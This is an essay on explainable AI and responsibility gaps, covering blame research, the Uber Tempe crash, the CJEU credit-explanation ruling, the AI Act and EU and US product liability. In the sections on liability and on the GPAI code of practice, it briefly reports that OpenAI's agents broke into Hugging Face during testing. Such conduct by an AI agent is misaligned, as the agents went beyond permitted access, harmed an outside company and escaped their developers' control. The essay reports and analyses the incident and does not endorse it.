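In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can often close the culpability gap if a person makes the final decision. They think closing it matters because people who can be blamed have an incentive to be careful, and because someone who has been wronged should have somebody to be justly angry with.

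Their argument starts from the epistemic condition, which is that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

In Baum and colleagues' main example, Herbert, a human-resources manager, uses hiring software that a trustworthy organisation has approved. The software recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman, but doesn't show this, and Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. They conclude that he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. If the software had explained its recommendation, he could have recognised the discrimination and would have been responsible for going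 along with it.

In another version, Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and a foreign language she speaks. The software leaves her out of its top three. Its ranking may reflect bias, or it may reflect something Herbert missed, such as that people with April's qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. When the software's list matches his, it makes no difference to his decision. Without explanations, the software is either useless to Herbert or takes away the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

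Baum and colleagues want the software to give what they call a reason explanation, which would state the facts that counted for and against April, how much each counted, and whether any fact cancelled another. Herbert could then check whether the software got a fact wrong or gave a true fact the wrong weight.

For example, suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, as evidence of April's bad character, or both. Herbert could learn from a correct counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April without the bribe, but he still wouldn't know which role the bribe played. He might agree that the degree should count for less but not think less of April for what her mother did.

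Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, similarly argues that explanations support responsibility by allowing people to justify what they do.

### Is ignorance always an excuse?

Herbert doesn't know that the software discriminates, but he knows that approved systems can have hidden biases. If he could easily have asked for the software's rejection rates by race and sex but didn't, his ignorance is a poor excuse, as it is for Chockler and Halpern's doctor who overlooked a well-documented danger. Baum and colleagues allow for this kind of indirect responsibility, but they stipulate that Herbert had good grounds to trust the software. In practice, people will often disagree about whether the grounds were good enough.

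A system's good record can also justify believing its advice, as Durán and Jongsma argued. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) describe a "deferential radiologist" who suspects that a tumour is malignant but works with an AI system that has a better record than hers. If the system had been right in 90 of their last 100 disagreements, deferring to it would hardly be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, or that nobody may know what their records are. The reply is stronger for hiring than for medicine, since a biopsy can settle whether a tumour was malignant, while Herbert will never find out how the people he rejected would have done in the job.

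Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. Because nobody can check whether a candidate was the best, people have to judge the considerations that went into the choice. Robbins doubts that anyone can tell whether an explanation reports those considerations accurately. He compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody else can read, and thinks explanations of this kind are unlikely to have any ethical value.

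This is too pessimistic, because Herbert's company could change the college on April's application and see whether her ranking changed. Robbins has a stronger case for saying that a hiring committee should debate what makes a good candidate, which it can do without any software.

In a 2025 article, *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?*, Isaac Taylor finds significant limits to how far existing explanation methods can close responsibility gaps. He suggests that different circumstances may require different techniques, some of which may not exist yet.

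Timing is one difficulty. Matthias worried that people can't foresee what a learning machine will do. A feature attribution for the ventilator network's advice might help the doctor who is about to act on it, but it comes too late for the manufacturer, who approved the network months earlier. The manufacturer needs to know how the network will behave with new patients, and an explanation of one patient's result is little help in predicting that.

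The explanation also has to be true. Suppose the software reports that it ranked April low for lack of experience, when the real reason was her race. Herbert checks her application, finds that she has a little less experience than the others, and rejects her. He now has a better excuse than if the software had given no reason, so the false explanation widens the gap. Baum and colleagues suggest producing reason explanations with a simpler model that imitates the software, much as LIME does. But Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model whose decisions LIME attributes to a harmless feature.

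### Knowing without being able to act

Baum and colleagues focus on knowledge rather than control, but they concede that an automated car may not have time for an "explained handover" to a human driver. They think that if such cars were much safer than human drivers, it might be right to leave the human out and accept the responsibility gap. They expect this to apply in only a limited number of cases, such as those with extreme time pressure or very little at stake.

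Milder time pressure is common, however. If a doctor receives 60 recommendations in a shift and needs three minutes to check the reasons for each, checking them all takes three hours. A hospital that provides the explanations but allows only half an hour for checking gives the doctor time to use ten of them. Porter and colleagues' condition that a duty must be achievable would excuse the doctor for failing to check all 60, though perhaps not for ignoring an obvious warning.

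Herbert may also lack the authority to act on an explanation. Suppose he reads it and suspects bias, but company policy allows only a director to overrule the software, and the director refuses. Herbert now has a new duty to object and perhaps to refuse to take part. He can be blamed if he keeps quiet, but the director bears most of the responsibility for the rejection.

In both cases the explanation removes a person's excuse without giving them any more power. That might suit an employer, which is probably the biggest danger in using explanations to close responsibility gaps.

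### Could an explanation shift the blame?

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can direct blame away from designers. A system that gives reasons may look like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the system. They may also blame the person the decision was about. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have been enough, the refusal can look like the applicant's fault, even if the applicant has no way of earning more. Designers choose what the explanation contains, so they could encourage either impression on purpose.

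Three experiments by some of the same researchers tested part of this argument. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 people in the United States (209, 406 and 538 in the three studies) each read about a harmful decision by an AI system. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and its user (the organisation that had adopted the system) deserved.

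In one study, participants read about a company's system that rejected a woman for a programming job. In another, a hospital's system decided that a woman with heart attack symptoms wasn't a critical case, and she waited eight hours. Some participants read that a doctor then examined her and prescribed medication, while others read that she had a heart attack and died. The third study added cases of kidney failure and racial discrimination. The system gave either no explanation, an ordinary one (such as that the applicant lacked experience), or a discriminatory one (that she was a woman).

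Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the system, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer most and for the user somewhat less, but had almost no effect on blame for the system. In the hiring study, the type of explanation accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the user. How much people blamed the hospital depended most on whether the patient died.

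How much participants blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who explained their ratings by rejecting that idea gave the system about 1.4 points less blame. Those who emphasised the machine's part in the decision gave it about 1.8 points more. They also blamed the developer slightly more, so in these studies blaming the machine did not reduce the blame placed on its developer.

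The results suggest that people don't blame a system more because it gives reasons. They also don't support the hope that explanations will direct people to the right human, unless the explanation reveals wrongdoing. A sensible company would not let its software say that it rejected an applicant for being a woman. If a developer can choose between explanations, as Bordt and colleagues showed a bank often could, the public is more likely to get one that cites the applicant's experience.

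The experiments did not test the other half of the 2022 argument, because nobody rated how much the applicant or the patient was to blame. Each explanation was also a single sentence, which may work differently from a long answer from a language model. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, so the effect may depend on the setting. The ratings also measure whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame.

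### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In all three of these studies, the AI system made the decision by itself. Real systems often have a doctor, pilot or driver who is supposed to supervise them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that this person tends to take too much of the blame for failures they had little control over. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

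Baum and colleagues see the same arrangement more favourably. They think having a human in the loop helps when many people have contributed to a harm, because it provides "at least one easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility, though they insist that this person must have the knowledge that responsibility requires. But the person who is easy to find may not be the one most at fault, and an organisation that has found somebody to blame may have less reason to look further.

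Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) extend the idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They worry that clinicians will have to check an AI system's recommendations and bear the legal consequences of its mistakes, without enough understanding of the recommendations or practical control over them. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing complaints, says in a paper covered by Mondaq that a doctor who rejects good AI advice could face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows bad advice could become the "liability sink".

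An explanation might protect the doctor from blame or make blame more likely. If it shows that the ventilator network's advice depends on a clearly wrong oxygen reading, the doctor can ignore the advice and record why. But if the doctor is busy and misses the explanation, the hospital can later point out that it was on the screen. Which outcome is more likely depends on the doctor's workload and training, and on whether colleagues support people who overrule the system.

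To test whether explanations can help to create moral crumple zones, an experiment could add a named supervisor to the stories that Lima and colleagues used, then vary whether the supervisor saw an explanation and how long they had to read it. If an explanation increased blame for the supervisor even when they had only a second to act, that would be good evidence that explanations can have this effect.

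### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had done in some detail.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
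|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary object |
| Just under 1.5 | It identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 1.2 | The car was travelling at 40 mph |
| 0.2 | The system alerted the operator |

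The detection time comes from the NTSB report as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported the repeated changes of classification. According to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, each change made the system start tracking Herzberg afresh, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's developers had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically.

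This is a good explanation of the perception failure, but it would have been no use to the operator. At 40 mph a car travels about 3.6 metres in 0.2 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an explanation and act on it. She also did not need to know why the perception system had failed, because her job was to watch the road. An in-car camera showed her looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

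She therefore doesn't perfectly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had a clear duty, and she would probably have had time to brake if she had been looking ahead. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

But Uber had made her the last safeguard. Fortune reported that less than five months earlier, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, while some other companies used two. The unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. People find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works, so a company that depends on one person to stay alert should expect lapses. The managers who made these decisions had far more time to think than the operator.

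In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Baum and colleagues call her "the most salient candidate for bearing responsibility, although not the only one." It was probably also much easier to prove a case against someone filmed looking down than against managers whose decisions had built up over months. A better explanation of why the system kept reclassifying Herzberg wouldn't have changed that. A case against the managers would have needed evidence of who approved the change to a single driver, who agreed to disable the emergency braking, and what warnings they had received about relying on the operator instead.

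The explanation was more useful for preventing another crash. Uber changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

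## What do liability law and regulation ask of explanations?

A court can order a manufacturer to compensate a patient without deciding that anyone deserves blame, so the law can sometimes provide a remedy even where a moral responsibility gap remains. How much explanation a legal rule requires depends on its purpose. A customer who wants to challenge a refusal of credit needs to understand the refusal. An injured patient has to prove a claim against a company that knows far more about its product. Regulators want companies to decide, before any harm occurs, who must prevent it. European Union law treats these purposes separately and gives the person affected a right to an explanation only for challenging a decision.

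### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

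An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company disclosed nothing more and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges referred several questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

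The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the company used. A company can't refuse because the process is complicated. Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't satisfy the rule, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

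The words "actually applied" in effect legally require explanations to be faithful, since a plausible but false explanation wouldn't describe what the company did. CK could see that something was wrong because her good score didn't fit the refusal, but most customers will have nothing to compare an explanation with. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had therefore proposed giving CK the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

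CK doesn't automatically get all of that. If the company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. This is sensible because an official with the formula can check an explanation that the customer can't. But the company can still choose among true explanations, as Bordt and colleagues showed.

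Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, doubt that machine-generated explanations can do what the law expects of reasons. Having to justify a decision may make a person think harder before making it, but it has no such effect on a model. They conclude that these explanations mainly serve to get people to trust a system, whether or not it deserves trust. CK's case partly answers this objection, because the duty to explain falls on a company whose staff can feel pressure, and her request exposed a mismatch that the company now has to explain. But few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for more than five years, as she did.

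### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though EU judges read this fairly broadly. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The right probably doesn't cover a decision by a manager who looks at a score but really makes up their own mind.

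Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, can apply even if a person makes the final decision. It lets someone significantly affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, adds that the decision should be one based "mainly" on the system's output (text reproduced by Springlex). An employer would therefore have to explain what part an AI system's ranking played in its decision, which is close to Buijsman's proposal to explain decisions instead of models.

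The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It wouldn't help a patient harmed by the ventilator network, because the Act deals with medical devices in a different annex. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European federation of consumer organisations, therefore treats it as a fallback for cases the GDPR doesn't cover.

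It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's main duties for Annex III systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to December 2, 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date stayed the same. The right therefore appears to have applied since August.

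But the test for whether a system counts as high-risk is itself in one of the postponed sections. Also, under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt every Annex III system now in use from Article 86 as well. A customer could reply that the Annex III list already exists, and that the official reason for the delay, mainly that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, has little to do with explaining a decision. That seems the better reading of the purpose, but the wording gives companies a serious argument, and a court would have to settle it.

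People may not know to ask, either. The duty to tell them that such a system is being used also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

BEUC wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. It also wants each explanation to help the customer spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. That is a lot to expect from an explanation of one decision, because a customer who learns that income was the main factor still won't know whether the developer tested the system properly. The regulator would need the developer's records to find out.

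### Proving a claim without explaining the model

A right to contest a decision does little for a patient who has already suffered an injury. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, gives such patients a stronger route to compensation. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market, or first put into service, from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. (A correction in May 2026 closed a one-day gap between the two.)

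Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI, courts must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

The directive reduces the need to explain a neural network's output when proving that the network is defective, partly by giving claimants access to evidence. If a claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an understandable form. According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, the company may also have to compile new documents from the evidence it has. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the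 order to what is necessary.

The directive also contains presumptions, which a court accepts unless the company disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
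| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult is probably the most important one for AI. The Council of the European Union's text names machine learning as a technology that can make proof this difficult. One of its examples is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant doesn't have to explain which characteristics of the system cause the difficulty.

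### An injured patient's claim

Suppose a manufacturer starts selling the ventilator network in the EU in March 2027. The network advises removing a woman's breathing tube, her doctor agrees, and staff have to put it back an hour later. Lack of oxygen leaves her with a lasting injury. Her lawyers have the hospital's record of the advice and an intensive-care specialist's opinion that she wasn't ready. That should be enough to make the claim plausible.

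The court orders the manufacturer to disclose its test results. They show that the network advised removal too early for 2% of patients overall, but for 9% of those with her lung disease. The manufacturer had not warned hospitals about this. Even with a feature attribution, nobody can say why the network gave the wrong advice in her case. Her lawyers can still argue that a network is likely to be defective if it makes a dangerous error more than four times as often in a recognisable group of patients as in patients overall.

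They also have to link the defect to the injury, because some patients suffer the same injury even when staff remove the tube at the right time. Suppose that this happens to 4 in 100 similar patients whose tubes come out on time, and to 12 in 100 whose tubes come out too early. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 8 of those 12 injuries would not have happened without the early removal:

chance that early removal caused the injury = (12 − 4) / 12 ≈ 67%

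National courts often require a high degree of probability, and 67% might not meet that standard. But to gain the presumption, the claimant only has to show that the defect is a likely cause. The directive doesn't define "likely" numerically, so courts in different countries may disagree, but 67% could reasonably count. If the court accepts this, the claimant can win without anyone explaining the network's output.

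The presumption gives the manufacturer a reason to find an explanation, and the manufacturer is much better placed to find one than the claimant. It could rerun the same version of the network with a corrected oxygen reading and show that the network then advises waiting. That would suggest someone entered the wrong reading, though the court might ask why the network hadn't flagged it. The manufacturer could also try to show that the doctor had already decided to remove the tube. A company that hasn't kept the old version of its network may be unable to make the first argument.

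If the network had failed to keep a legally required log of her case, the court would presume a defect. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but the European Union has postponed this duty for medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a claimant would need to find a logging requirement elsewhere.

The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed this defence. A neural network's opacity shouldn't be enough to prove this. If testing the network on patients with her disease would have revealed the problem, the defect was discoverable even if nobody could explain it.

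Even if the doctor should have noticed that the patient wasn't ready, the manufacturer would still owe her full compensation, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's mistake. In Benavides v. Tesla, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages because the driver was also at fault. The European rule protects the patient, but it may reduce the pressure on the doctor. The doctor's conduct could still matter, though, because the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

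A presumption can make a manufacturer pay for an injury its product didn't cause. On the invented figures, that would happen in about a third of such cases if the manufacturer had no evidence to rebut it. Other hospitals also wouldn't learn from the judgment how to prevent the next injury. Someone would still have to find out why the network does badly for patients with this disease.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

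The European Union limits these claims to individuals, so a company can't use the directive to recover its own losses. Even for individuals, it covers only:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

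The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, though an injured patient can recover earnings lost because of the injury. CK couldn't have used it to claim over her phone contract, and neither could a job applicant rejected by a biased system. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business.

The exclusion of financial loss matters more as people let AI agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. If such an agent sent a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer would have to rely on contract law or other national rules and could not use the directive's presumptions.

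### The AI Liability Directive and the fight to revive it

The European Commission planned to fill part of this gap with the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. The directive covered claims that someone, such as an AI system's manufacturer or an organisation using the system, had been at fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

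The European Parliament debated the decision on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. She wants similar rules for AI that also cover development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Her side wants less regulation.

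Recent incidents with AI agents prompted much of this dispute. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members are concerned that people and businesses lack full protection when AI companies' experiments harm them. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

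The Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a phone charger, which weakens the charger comparison as an argument for a new law. The case for a new law is stronger for harm during testing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company, and a model still in testing may not count as on the market or in service. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine developers, but a fine would not compensate Hugging Face. Opponents could fairly reply that a technology company with good logs can bring an ordinary negligence claim much more easily than an injured patient can.

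Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest a broader change in which the law could presume that everyone involved in developing, supplying and using a system is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. The law could also recognise partial duties, so that a hospital might be liable for failing to report a fault that only the manufacturer could fix. This would make it harder for companies to escape liability by blaming one another. Custers and colleagues accept that it could also discourage innovation and wouldn't close every gap in liability.

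### Deciding in advance who manages the risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to make responsibilities clear before harm occurs. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 concerns who must manage the most serious, or "systemic", risks from advanced models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities a developer must assign. The events before the Hugging Face intrusion illustrate what each might involve.

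| Responsibility | Main task | What it might have meant at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk, for example through a board committee | Ask whether the agents' behaviour in May and June pointed to a wider problem |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Decide whether to stop the June test |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and monitor their work | Make sure that senior staff understood the importance of the message board |
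| Risk assurance | Check independently whether the arrangements are adequate | Test whether security alerts reached people who could act on them |

The developer must describe in its safety framework who has these responsibilities. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which they take a balanced approach to risk. A safety manager with no authority over computing power, for example, may be unable to run the tests needed to decide whether a model is safe.

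None of the four responsibilities depends on an explanation of how the model works. The allocation records who was supposed to act on a warning, which no explanation of the model could show. After an incident, investigators could compare the allocation with emails and meeting notes to see whether that person knew about the problem and had the power to deal with it. A written allocation could also protect the wrong people if a company names a junior manager as the owner of a risk but leaves launch decisions to executives. Investigators should therefore look at who made the decisions as well as who was named.

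### How American courts approach the same problem

American claimants don't get a presumption just because an AI system is complicated. In a negligence case, they have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that carelessness caused the harm. Product liability can apply without carelessness, but in many states a claimant who challenges a product's design has to show that a safer design was feasible. The closest equivalent to the European presumptions is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it. A single wrong prediction from a network known to be imperfect would rarely qualify.

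Safety approval can also block a liability claim. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval for medical devices largely prevents patients from suing under state law over a device's design. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding process, which generally leaves patients more room to sue. In the EU, approval alone is not a defence to a product liability claim.

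American claimants do have discovery, the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. This lets them build a case around what a company knew, as the plaintiffs did in Benavides v. Tesla. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, and that OpenAI rushed safety testing before releasing the model. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The parents could prove both allegations from internal records without explaining why the model wrote any particular sentence.

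In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas expressed in the app's conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

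If a claimant relies on an explanation of a model, an expert will usually have to present it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must first find that the expert's methods are probably reliable and that the expert has applied them properly. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues' results would make those questions difficult for an expert who used a SHAP chart to argue that a higher oxygen reading would have changed the ventilator network's advice. The expert would do better to rerun the network with that reading.
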